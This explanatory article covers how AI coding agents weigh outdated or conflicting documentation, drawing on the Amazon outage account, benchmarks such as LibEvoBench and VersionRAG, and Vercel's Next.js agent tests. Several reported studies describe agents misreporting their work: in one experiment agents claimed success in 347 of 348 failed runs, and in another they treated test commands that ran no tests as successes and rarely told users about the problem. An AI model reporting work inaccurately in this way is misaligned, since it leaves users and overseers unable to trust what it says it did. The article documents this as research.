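# How AI agents should weigh conflicting and outdated technical references

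## What goes wrong when an agent relies on an outdated reference?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as search, file reading and a command line. Agents that write software or do research consult references, meaning any text that supplies a technical fact, such as documentation, manuals, standards, papers, forum answers or a company's internal notes. Some of these are out of date when the agent reads them. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages of its retail website and app involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

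Amazon published this account on 11 March in a post disputing the Financial Times's reporting from that week. It said that the outages were separate and unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. It called the cause of that one "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have. It had since updated its internal guidance. It denied that its cloud business, AWS, was involved in the incidents, or that engineers working with AI now needed new approvals.

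The press account is broader than Amazon's. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, drew on the Financial Times and CNBC to report four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices. An internal document at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the Financial Times saw both versions and found the phrase missing from the later one. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed another Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, a rule Amazon denies having made.

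So the two sides disagree about how many incidents involved AI and whether Amazon tightened its rules, but not about the wiki, because everything public about it comes from Amazon. The company has not published what the wiki contained, what advice the tool gave, which tool it was or which outage followed. Roytburg's headline links the website's crash to the wiki, but Amazon does not say in its post that the wiki incident was the six-hour outage. The kind of tool is also uncertain. Amazon called it "an AI tool" in the post, while a spokesperson quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* called it an agent.

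Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the rest of its description. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on cloud costs, used the same facts to describe a chain of events in which the tool read stale documents and gave bad advice, the engineer followed it, and there were too few safeguards to stop one person's mistake from reaching the live site. That account is consistent with Amazon's point about safeguards and still counts the outdated wiki as one of the causes.

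### How a reference reaches an agent

Model memory is what a language model learned from text during training and can state without looking anything up. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model memory doesn't include changes made after training ended, so if a library's maintainers renamed a function later, the model still has the old name.

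Retrieval makes up for this by fetching outside text and adding it to the model's input before the model answers. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) describes the technique, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, as conditioning a model on relevant documents while it generates. An agent does this many times during a task. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a search. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result to the input, which the model then processes to produce its next step. The retrieved page, the user's request and the output of earlier commands are now all in one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence shows how old the page is unless the page includes a date or version number, or the tool adds one.

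Coding agents get documentation from several sources, which age differently. Web search returns whatever ranks well, which may be the official manual or a ten-year-old forum answer. A documentation server stores documents and returns passages from them when an agent queries it. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes one built for a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines of code. It held 34 documents, most covering one subsystem each, and agents queried it 1,478 times over 218 working sessions. It found documents by matching keywords, which ignores their age.

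Project files are closer to the code. They include READMEs, comments, and the instruction files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) that many coding agents load at the start of each session. Installed packages are the closest. They are the copies of outside libraries on the machine where the project runs, and they contain source code and often some documentation. An agent that reads them is reading about the version in use, although a comment inside a package can be wrong too.

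### The kinds of conflict

"Outdated" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

- *A page for the wrong version.* Python's current manual describes `str.removeprefix`, which arrived in Python 3.9. The page is correct, but in a project that still runs on Python 3.8 the call fails.
- *A stale page*, once correct and made wrong by a later change. In Vasilopoulos's project a document on the combat system still named data fields that had since moved to a new system. An agent that relied on it sent the damage calculations through a deprecated path, meaning code on its way out.
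- *A published error with its correction elsewhere.* RFC 6238, the internet standard behind the one-time codes in authenticator apps, gives a single secret key for all its test values. An erratum, which is an official correction issued separately, explains that two of the three hash functions need longer keys. The standard's own text still has the mistake.
- *A withdrawn paper.* In March 2023 *Nature* published a report of superconductivity near room temperature in a lutetium compound, and in November it retracted the paper. A copy saved in between carries no notice.
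- *Two current sources that disagree.* RFC 3986 and the WHATWG URL Standard both define web addresses. Under the WHATWG rules a backslash in a web address counts as a forward slash; the RFC's grammar does not allow a backslash at all. Two programs built on different standards can therefore disagree about which server an address points to.
- *A source that contradicts model memory.* Years of tutorials for the data library pandas used `DataFrame.append`, which version 2.0 removed in 2023. A model trained mostly on older code will tend to produce the old call, and the current manual contradicts it. The reverse also happens, when model memory holds the newer fact and a search brings up an old page.

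When two references conflict, an agent isn't told whether one is outdated or both are current and disagree. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository (a project's folder of code, with its history) in which two instruction files gave different locations for the same kind of code. The code had moved and one file was stale, so the repository's history could settle the conflict, even though both files looked current. In the backslash conflict, someone has to choose which standard the program should follow, because no history can settle it.

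*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al.) sorted general web questions in a similar way. Its dataset pairs 458 questions with about nine search results each, and expert annotators assigned each question a type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts: 161 questions with no conflict, 115 whose differing answers could all be correct, 115 on contested topics, 62 on which sources disagreed because the answer had changed over time, and 5 on which some sources were wrong. So when sources disagreed on a factual question with one right answer, the usual reason was that some were out of date. This ratio can't be assumed for ordinary searches, because the dataset draws partly on collections built around changing facts, and its questions aren't technical.

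That dataset covers only disagreements among sources. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on conflicts between a source and a model's memory and finds no consistent pattern. In some experiments, models answered from memory, and in others they followed the retrieved text when it was coherent. The earliest of these experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used far weaker models than those now in use.

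### Why the failure is hard to see

An outdated page is harder to recognise as wrong than an invented function name, which tends to fail the first time someone runs the code. The page was once correct, so its examples worked, its terms match those on neighbouring pages, other pages link to it, and it may be at an official address. All of this remains true after the software changes, so apart from the date, nearly everything a careful reader would use to judge the page still counts in its favour.

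A reference's date may not help much when software changes quickly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists 63 releases that changed documented behaviour between the version used in its underlying course and the version the book was checked against. It puts the half-life of a reference work in this field at weeks, so a page that looks current because it is only two months old can still be wrong.

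Code written from an outdated page often runs without an error. In version 1 of the numerical library NumPy, adding the ordinary Python number 3.0 to a single 32-bit NumPy value gave a 64-bit result. Since version 2, released in 2024, the result stays at 32 bits, so a program that relies on the old rule carries fewer correct digits but raises no error. The combat code in Vasilopoulos's project also looked correct. The mistake surfaced only in testing, and finding the cause took manual diagnosis. He counted at least two such episodes. This is one developer's experience on one project, without a control, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

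Mehtiyev and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment. They took stale lines from the instruction files of three real projects and had two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line was a test command in a Python project called pyflow, which had been correct until the tests moved to another folder in July 2026. With the stale line in place, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The testing program couldn't find the folder, so it ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which print only part of a text. A command shell normally reports the status of the last program in a pipe, and that program had succeeded, so the call counted as a success.

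In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished repair ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected line. The agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the correct command, so the final results alone would have shown no difference.

The damage here was small, about two extra tool calls per run for Sonnet and no measurable harm for Haiku, partly because the project had working tests elsewhere that the agents soon found. A wiki page about running a live service may have no such tests, so the first sign of trouble can be an outage. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports a near miss of this sort at the code-review company CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false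 assumptions about the company's system, and a vice-president there said the code would have taken down the production database. Nolan does not report where the assumptions came from, so an outdated reference is only one possibility.

### Choosing, trusting and telling

Across the pyflow project and one other, agents acted on an outdated line in the instruction file in 133 runs. They still reached the right tests or the right folder in 130 of them. The final message told the user about the mismatch in only 21 runs, and no agent corrected the file or suggested that anyone should. The agents had been asked to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone didn't violate their instructions, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

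An agent, or whoever sets up its tools, first decides which texts enter the input, for which version of the software, and whether to look for corrections. The agent then has to decide how far to trust each text. It can compare the text with other sources, the code and model memory, or run a test. What it tells the user determines whether a person can catch what the agent missed. The name of the wiki page and the date of its last edit might have warned Amazon's engineer, but Amazon has not disclosed whether the tool supplied either.

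## Does the right documentation correct what a model remembers wrongly?

The right documentation usually corrects what a model remembers wrongly if the agent opens the page. But agents often don't open it, and code written with the correct page in view still fails fairly often. A model's memory is another source for an agent to weigh, strong on some subjects and weak on others. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that memory is right, using about 125,000 test items covering 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy.

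### What models remember about each version

To establish the right answers, Cipollone and colleagues installed every version, listed its functions and compared the list with the official documentation's index. This gave them a record of when each function existed and which parameters (named inputs) it took. They called a function stable if it stayed the same throughout and evolving if maintainers had added, removed or altered it. Between 33% and 71% of functions were evolving, depending on the library.

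The models filled in a missing call in real code from public projects that required a particular version of the library, named functions from descriptions, and wrote out function signatures (the full list of parameters) for a given version. The thirteen models ranged from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, and included three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. They had no tools and no reasoning budget (text for working through a problem before answering), so the scores reflect memory alone.

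A program checked each wrong answer against the record and put it in one of three groups:

- *Invented*: the function or parameter appears in no version that the researchers examined.
- *Wrong but real*: the function exists in the target version, but it isn't the one the task called for.
- *Anachronistic*: the function or parameter is valid in some version of the library, but not in the target version.

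GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the largest Qwen3.5 scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was widest for the newest releases. It also appears in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training data extends past every version in the test, so an early training cutoff can't explain it in these models. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gap to how little time people had to write code for recent versions before the models were trained. They inferred this from the pattern of scores because they could not inspect the companies' training data.

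Anachronistic function names were rare in every model. When unsure, the models fell back on common functions that exist in nearly all versions, which put those answers in the wrong-but-real group. Anachronistic parameters were more common. When GPT-5.5 wrote out the signatures of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 87.1% of the parameters it gave were correct, 6.3% belonged to another version and 6.5% were invented. In ordinary calls, only 1.5% were anachronistic, probably because a call needs few parameters and the model can leave out the ones it is unsure of.

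The scoring counts a real function as an error if it isn't the expected one, even when it would have done the job. Nobody ran the completed code, so an answer could be marked correct even if the code would fail. On GitChameleon 2.0, a smaller 2025 benchmark that does run the code, leading models solved about half of the version-specific tasks.

### A version number is not documentation

Cipollone and colleagues also varied how much information the prompt contained. Given only the surrounding code, models had to guess which call was missing. Adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Also naming the required library version changed some answers but brought no further gain overall. The researchers conclude that the models lack the version-specific knowledge they would need to use the version number.

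Adding a date or version number to a question can correct an outdated answer when the model also has the current fact in memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four open-weight models gave an outdated answer to a factual question although the newer fact was also in memory. Putting a date in front of the question led the models to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of those cases. The researchers included only cases in which they could show that the model held the newer fact, and their attempt to detect such conflicts automatically did little better than chance. An agent in the middle of a task therefore can't tell whether a date or version number will help.

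The gain of 10 to 20 points doesn't show that documentation corrects outdated memory, because much of it may come from the description making the task clearer. The researchers had removed the function's name, its signature and any mention of versions from the description, leaving an explanation of what the missing code was for but nothing about what had changed. To test whether a page can override memory, a researcher has to put one in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned.

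### Why an agent may never open the page

A model inside an agent writes hundreds of calls in a single file. Cipollone and colleagues argue that it looks up a call only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs doesn't reveal one. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and a reasoning budget on 16,444 PyTorch items, each of which named the required version, and it never searched. The result probably overstates the problem, because the instructions described the model as a code completion assistant and told it to return only the replacement text, whereas a coding agent normally has more freedom.

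The same habit appears outside programming. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked eight models with web search for recommendations in which the obvious candidate had recently died or left office. One request, made shortly after Tony Hoare died, was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. At high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether such a person was alive. When the request didn't ask this, accuracy on deaths fell by a median of 27.5 points with the companies' own search tools. In most set-ups, the agent had never searched for the change in more than three-quarters of these failures.

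More reasoning led some models to search more often, but it can't recover a detail that a model never learned. GPT-5.4 searched on 41.5% of the requests involving a death at low effort and on 97.5% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.7 searched on only 77% even at high effort. In LibEvoBench, where the reasoning models worked only from memory, a reasoning budget raised scores but didn't close the gap. GPT-5.1's deficit on evolving PyTorch functions grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it.

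Searching works well when models do it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested Mistral Small on 191 questions about news that appeared after its training. The model searched on only 39 of them and answered 38 of those correctly. It declined to answer 90 of the other 152, so it often seemed to detect that it lacked the answer but still didn't search.

An agent's own past success also discourages checking. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, carry out a task such as scheduling a meeting. They then silently changed the tool and set a similar task. The agents could find the current documentation with one search. Agents new to the task looked it up in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with one earlier success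 looked it up in at most 6% of runs. The service accepted their outdated calls and ignored the parts it didn't recognise, so a meeting could end up with no participants. When complete documentation was available, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. The outdated information came from the agent's conversation history, not its training, but it caused harm in the way Cipollone and colleagues describe, because the old call seemed to work.

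Coding agents use documentation unevenly. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, a 2026 study of logs from real coding sessions, counts at least one contact with documentation in 238 of 380 Claude Code sessions and 16 of 43 OpenAI Codex sessions. These figures include documents that the agents wrote themselves, and they can't be used to rank the two products because of how the researchers chose the sessions. The traces contain no step in which an agent checked what it had taken from a document.

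Memory also influences which page an agent opens. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, tracked where models got the addresses of the web pages they tried to read. For Claude Fable 5, a stronger and newer model than any in LibEvoBench, 26.7% of attempts went to sites that had not come up in its searches, including well-known sources such as the US securities regulator. Remembered addresses failed significantly more often than addresses found by searching, because the page didn't exist or the site blocked automated readers. An agent would get no such error from a remembered address for an old edition of a manual, because the page would open normally.

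### With the page in the prompt

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict using 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. In 45 cases, the maintainers had withdrawn a function or marked it for removal and recommended a replacement. In 128, they had modified a function, often by changing a single parameter, and in 97 they had added a new function. For each change, the models had to write a short program that used the function in its current form.

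Ashik and colleagues tested each model under several conditions. In one, the prompt contained only a short notice, for example that SciPy had dropped its `histogram` function and programmers should use NumPy's. Another added the full documentation page, with the signature, parameters and usage notes. They first measured adoption, meaning whether the program tried at all to follow the change. They then ran the programs that had adopted it, using the exact library version concerned, and counted how many finished without an error.

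| What the prompt contained | Adopted the change | Ran, of those that adopted it | Adopted and ran, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts, because the executable rate alone leaves out every program that ignored the change. The other columns are averages across models and types of change, so their product doesn't exactly match the last column. Full documentation made the largest difference, but even with the correct page in the prompt, about two programs in five either ignored the change or failed to run.

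The self-check was an instruction in the prompt to review the program before answering, without running any code, and confirm that the old function was gone, the replacement had all its required parameters, and no parameter was invented. Together with the instruction to reason step by step, this raised the executable rate from 66% to about 74%, a relative gain of 11.33%. Most of the gain came from the review. It helped most with modified and new functions.

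Ashik and colleagues examined the 976 programs that failed even with all this help. In 195, the model had not adopted the change. It ignored the notice and the page entirely in 42.1% of these, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. GPT-4o mini, asked to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function, called the older `unique` instead and gave the new name to a variable. The other 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%, and ordinary mistakes unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors, caused 47.9%. GPT-5 mini classified the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

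Modified functions were the hardest, with an executable rate of 58% even with documentation, against 77% for withdrawn functions. A withdrawn function's replacement has a new name, which makes the change easy to notice, whereas a modified function keeps its name and the model has to depart from the usage it remembers in one small detail. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for the programming language Rust in *RustEvo²*, where models succeeded on 65.8% of tasks involving newly approved functions but 38.0% of those where a function behaved differently and its signature looked the same.

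These rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The eleven models in Ashik's study were DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen in several sizes, from 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The tests on new functions also don't measure how models handle a conflict, since the models had no memory of those functions for the documentation to contradict. And a program that runs without an error can still give a wrong result.

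Newer models do better but still make library mistakes. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program built on LangChain, a fast-changing library for AI applications. Three of the program's import statements, the lines that load components from a library, pointed to places where LangChain no longer kept those components. The researchers then built a system that retrieves current documentation, writes the code and checks it automatically. On 300 tasks, the system reduced library errors by 38.1% with GPT-5 and by 54.6% with the open model Mistral, compared with asking the model for the code directly. The documentation accounted for only part of this reduction, because the checks also contributed.

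Xu and colleagues tested a closely parallel case with models from 2026. In one version of their experiment, the agent's input already included the tool's current description, which listed the field under its new name. Agents with no earlier experience nearly always used the new name, but agents that had once succeeded with the old name completed only 49% of the tasks. So having the correct description in the input was not enough for these models either, at least when a worked example of the old usage was also there.

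### When a wrong page replaces a right memory

If models mostly follow the documentation they are given, they will also follow it when it is wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics, chosen because every model answered them correctly from memory at least 80% of the time. When given a realistic document that argued for a wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the others. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of replies mentioned any conflict.

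When Luo and colleagues placed the false documents inside practical requests, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. An outdated manual page is closer to the most plausible ones because it was once correct. These experiments didn't involve code, and the models couldn't test claims, whereas a coding agent usually can.

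For programming, the best evidence on wrong pages comes from an older study, *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave four models correct documentation for four lesser-used Python libraries. Compared with working from memory, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with five retrieved pages newly solved 45% of all tasks and newly failed about 4%. Some failures occurred because the retrieved pages covered similar functions. For example, given the entries for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`, the model picked the wrong one. The 45% overstates the benefit of documentation, because the researchers had built each task from an example on its documentation page. In a separate test with different examples, the right page still raised success from 41–56%, depending on the model, to 66–83%.

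The researchers also put deliberate errors into the pages. A wrong function name in the example code cut GPT-4o mini's success by 37% on the lesser-used libraries, but by only 1% on pandas, which appears in millions of public files. The success of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fell by 20% even on pandas. Strong memory of a library gave some protection against a bad page, but that protection was weakest for the libraries where an agent most needs documentation.

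Even correct documentation can make a model's code less likely to run. In Ashik's study, full documentation lowered GPT-4o mini's executable rate on modified functions from 77.69% to 70.16%, and CodeLlama-13B's from 41.90% to 14.29%. The self-check, which prompted the models to compare their code with the documentation, raised these rates to 76.80% for GPT-4o mini and 64.17% for CodeLlama. It is unclear why the documentation alone hurt these two models, but the recovery suggests that they could use the information when prompted to check their code against it.

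An agent should prefer the documentation to its memory when the documentation matches the installed version and the question is about a detail that maintainers tend to change, such as a parameter, a default value or an import path. The case is strongest for recent releases and little-used libraries, which the agent is less likely to remember well. It should do so even when its confidence is high, because confidence is poor evidence that nothing has changed, and the outdated calls that matter most are those that raise no doubt.

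A documentation page deserves less trust when its version is unknown and it contradicts what the model remembers about a popular, stable function. The agent should then treat both answers as possible and check the installed package, because either source could be outdated. Accepting the search result by default can replace a correct memory with a wrong answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case where a model remembered the correct value of an identifier, but a web search returned a different one and the agents computed a wrong result from it. It also reports that models sometimes dropped a correct answer because a search found nothing.

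A missing page is even weaker evidence than a wrong one. `torch.Size`, the type PyTorch uses for the dimensions of its arrays, had been public since the library's earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't list it until version 2.4 in July 2024. Until then, an agent that relied only on the documentation would have concluded that this widely used type didn't exist. For this reason, Cipollone and colleagues checked the documentation against the installed packages. They recorded the answer as unknown in 3.4% of entries, where the two disagreed and they couldn't determine which was right.

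## How can an agent find the documentation for the version in use?

An agent can find the right documentation by reading the installed version from the project and then searching only the pages written for that version. An ordinary search instead ranks pages by how closely their text matches the question. Pages for neighbouring versions of a library have nearly identical text, so the search tends to return several versions together. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) calls this version conflation.

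### Why a search returns the wrong version

Their main example comes from the Python library PyTorch. Version 2.1 gave the class `torch.nn.Transformer` a parameter named `bias`, with a default value of `True`. Version 2.0 has no such parameter. Suppose someone working with PyTorch 2.0 asks what the default value of `bias` is. A standard retrieval system handles the question like this:

1. Before anyone asks anything, it cuts every documentation page into short passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
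2. It converts the question in the same way and compares it with all the passages.
3. Passages from the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 score highest, because they mention the class, the parameter and its default value. The page for 2.0 doesn't document the parameter, and it comes last of the seven versions in the collection.
4. The model receives the top passages, which give the default as `True`. If it repeats this, the user gets a value for a parameter that PyTorch 2.0 doesn't have.

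Only the "2.0" in the question points to the right page, and it has little effect on the embedding. The right page is also the worst match because the parameter doesn't exist in that version. The problem remains even when every version documents the item. In an example from the JavaScript platform Node.js, passages from two versions contradicted each other but had the same similarity score, 0.92.

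An agent can't reliably find the right version by sorting pages by date, because many projects maintain several release lines in parallel. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10, so the most recent page may describe an older line. A program also has to compare version numbers one component at a time, because sorting them as text puts 2.10.0 before 2.4.0.

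Some changes between versions aren't recorded on any page. The documentation for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's library for running language models, describes a feature called NVFP4 KV Cache from version 1.2.0rc6 onwards but not in 1.2.0rc5. Many pages describe the feature, but none gives the version in which Nvidia added it. Stuhlmann and colleagues call this an implicit change, meaning a difference between two versions that neither version's text states. A passage labelled with one version can show that a feature exists in that version, but not that it was missing from the previous one.

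Models tend to guess in this situation. When the researchers gave models labelled passages but no record of the differences, about 88% of the failures on questions about changes were confident wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance. Documentation writers can prevent some of these errors by printing the version beside each item. For example, the Go manual prints "added in go1.23.0" next to the method `sync.Map.Clear`.

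### Filter first, then rank

The remedy has three steps:

1. *Read the installed version.* The file in which a project lists its libraries, such as `package.json` in JavaScript, often gives only a range of acceptable versions. The lock file records the exact version that the package manager chose. The installed package is better evidence still, because someone may have changed the lock file without reinstalling.
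2. *Remove pages for other versions, then rank what is left.* In the PyTorch example, this leaves only the 2.0 page, which lists the parameters without `bias`.
3. *Compare neighbouring versions and index the differences.* A program goes through the versions in order and stores an entry for each change, with the version before and the version after. This gives questions about when something changed a text to retrieve.

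An agent without such an index can do the third step when it needs to, by comparing two versions of a page or of the package itself.

The second step doesn't apply when the user is asking for a version number. If a user asks which version of Go introduced `sync.Map.Clear`, filtering by the installed version could hide the answer. VersionRAG, built by Stuhlmann and colleagues, therefore uses a language model to classify each question before it searches. The four models they tested recognised every question about an implicit change but misclassified 22% to 30% of the questions about changelog entries, often because the question named a version and the model treated it as a filter.

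VersionRAG stores documentation as a graph that links each document to its versions in order, each version to its passages, and each pair of neighbouring versions to entries describing what changed. The system writes these entries from the changelog if there is one. Otherwise, a program compares the two texts line by line and a language model describes the differences. Indexing one more version takes 5,200 to 5,700 tokens (word fragments) of language-model processing, compared with at least 135,000 for a general-purpose graph system that reprocesses every passage.

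The researchers tested VersionRAG on 869 questions about 882 document versions from open-source projects, including Python, Node.js and Kubernetes. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Standard retrieval | Version structure | Version structure and indexed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.8% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40.5% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
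| Mistral Small 4 | 34.3% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 78.8% | 84.2% |

Most of the gain, 21 to 47 points, came from the version structure and didn't depend on the graph. With GPT-5.4 mini, the only model tested this way, a plain filter on version labels scored 85.5%. The graph without its indexed differences scored 86.1% on the same material, and the gap was not statistically significant. A team that already has a documentation search could therefore get most of the benefit by labelling each passage with its version and filtering on the label. If the files don't state their version in machine-readable form, a language model can extract it, with almost no loss of accuracy in a separate test.

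The indexed differences had almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary questions about content. They raised accuracy by an average of 28 points on questions about implicit changes and about 14 points on questions about changes listed in a changelog.

Real archives have gaps, so the researchers also tested VersionRAG with versions removed from the collection. With 26% of versions left, it identified the exact version of a change in only 19.6% of 107 questions, often because that version had been removed. But in 85% of the questions, it correctly identified the two remaining versions between which the change happened. An agent that can find only some versions should likewise give the interval instead of picking a version.

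The approach also worked on legislation. On 547 questions about dated versions of five UK Acts of Parliament, VersionRAG answered 68% to 75% correctly, compared with 21% to 26% for standard retrieval. A competing system that organises facts by date answered only 13% to 32% correctly, even though these versions are identified by date. The mismatch between dates and version numbers therefore can't be the only reason for its poor results on software, where it scored 34% to 52%.

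A coding agent would probably gain less than these figures suggest. The researchers kept the standard system deliberately minimal. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions from the same documents, using templates for the kinds of question that VersionRAG handles. The test included roughly equal numbers of each kind, but real users may ask about changes much less often. Each system retrieved documents only once before answering, whereas an agent can notice that a page is for the wrong version and search again. Stuhlmann and colleagues argue that an agent that explores more documents still finds conflicting versions, but they didn't test such an agent.

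VersionRAG also assumes that each document has a single sequence of versions. When maintainers add the same fix to Python 3.8 and 3.9, the fix has a different first version in each release line. The system filters by version only if the question states or implies one. People often don't mention a version when they ask a coding agent for help, so the agent has to get it from the project and add it to the question. In LibEvoBench, naming the version did little to help models working from memory, but a search tool can filter by it.

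### Documentation inside the package

The simplest way to match documentation to a version is to install the two together. Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, has done this since version 16.2, a change announced in March 2026 (Next.js, 2026). The installed package contains a copy of the manual in `node_modules/next/dist/docs/`, and upgrading the package replaces the manual too. The folder holds only one version, so the agent doesn't need to filter out others.

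The agent does need to know that the folder exists. New Next.js projects come with an AGENTS.md file that points to it. Since version 16.3, the command that starts a Next.js development server adds or updates this pointer in existing projects when it detects a coding agent. The inserted text, which Next.js reproduces in its guide for coding agents, has the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know". It contains a warning that the framework may differ from the model's training data and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing any code. For version 16.1 and earlier, a separate command detects the installed version, downloads the matching manual and adds an index of it to AGENTS.md.

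The pointer gives a location and no facts about how to use the framework, so little in it can become outdated. But the package leaves out the pages that explain individual error messages, so an agent has to fetch those from the website, where their addresses contain no version number. In a repository with several packages, Next.js may not be visible from the top folder, so the agent has to start from the folder that contains the instruction file.

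Vercel settled on this design after a test that it published in January 2026. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four set-ups on programming tasks that use features of Next.js 16 too new for the models' training data:

- Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks.
- With the documentation in a skill, a package of instructions and files that an agent can open when it decides to, it also passed 53%. In 56% of cases it never opened the skill.
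- With an added instruction to use the skill, it opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79%.
- With an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, which is always part of the agent's input, it passed 100%.

The test was small. The record of the code change that added the index, shown on the code-review site SemanticDiff, lists 19 tasks, and Vercel's percentages match 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes. Vercel also suggests that an unused skill may distract an agent, because one part of the score fell from 63% to 58% when the skill was present, but that is a difference of only one task out of 19.

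The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the agent was told that it must use the skill, it read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the web page correctly but left out a required change to the project's settings. It got both right when told to explore the project first and then use the skill.

Vercel argues that putting an index in the input helps because the agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up. This is only partly true, because the index lists file names and the agent still has to open a file. The agent automatically gets a reminder that the documentation exists and a list of what it covers. The index also came with an instruction to prefer retrieved information to what the model learned in training. Vercel didn't test the index and the instruction separately, so either could account for much of the gain.

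Later results cover many more agents. In the 17 March 2026 run of Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, all twelve agents passed more of the 21 tasks with the documentation than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, GPT-5.4 from 86% to 95%, and the weakest, Kimi K2.5, from 19% to 52%. Four agents passed every task with the documentation, and none passed more than 86% without it.

Newer models may gain less, because they may have learned about Next.js 16 in training. The table also may not count a task as a loss if an agent passed it only without the documentation, because a footnote describes the second column as showing additional tasks passed with the documentation. Vercel ran all these tests on its own product.

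### Documentation servers

For libraries that don't ship their documentation this way, an agent can query a server that indexes documentation for many libraries. Anthropic's plugin directory lists about 418,000 installations of one such server, Upstash's Context7. According to Mintlify's *Tools Reference*, a hosted copy of Context7's documentation, the agent first sends a library's name and gets back a list of matching entries, each with an identifier, the number of code examples, a reputation rating, a quality score and the available versions. It then picks an entry and sends the identifier with its question, and the server returns the most relevant passages.

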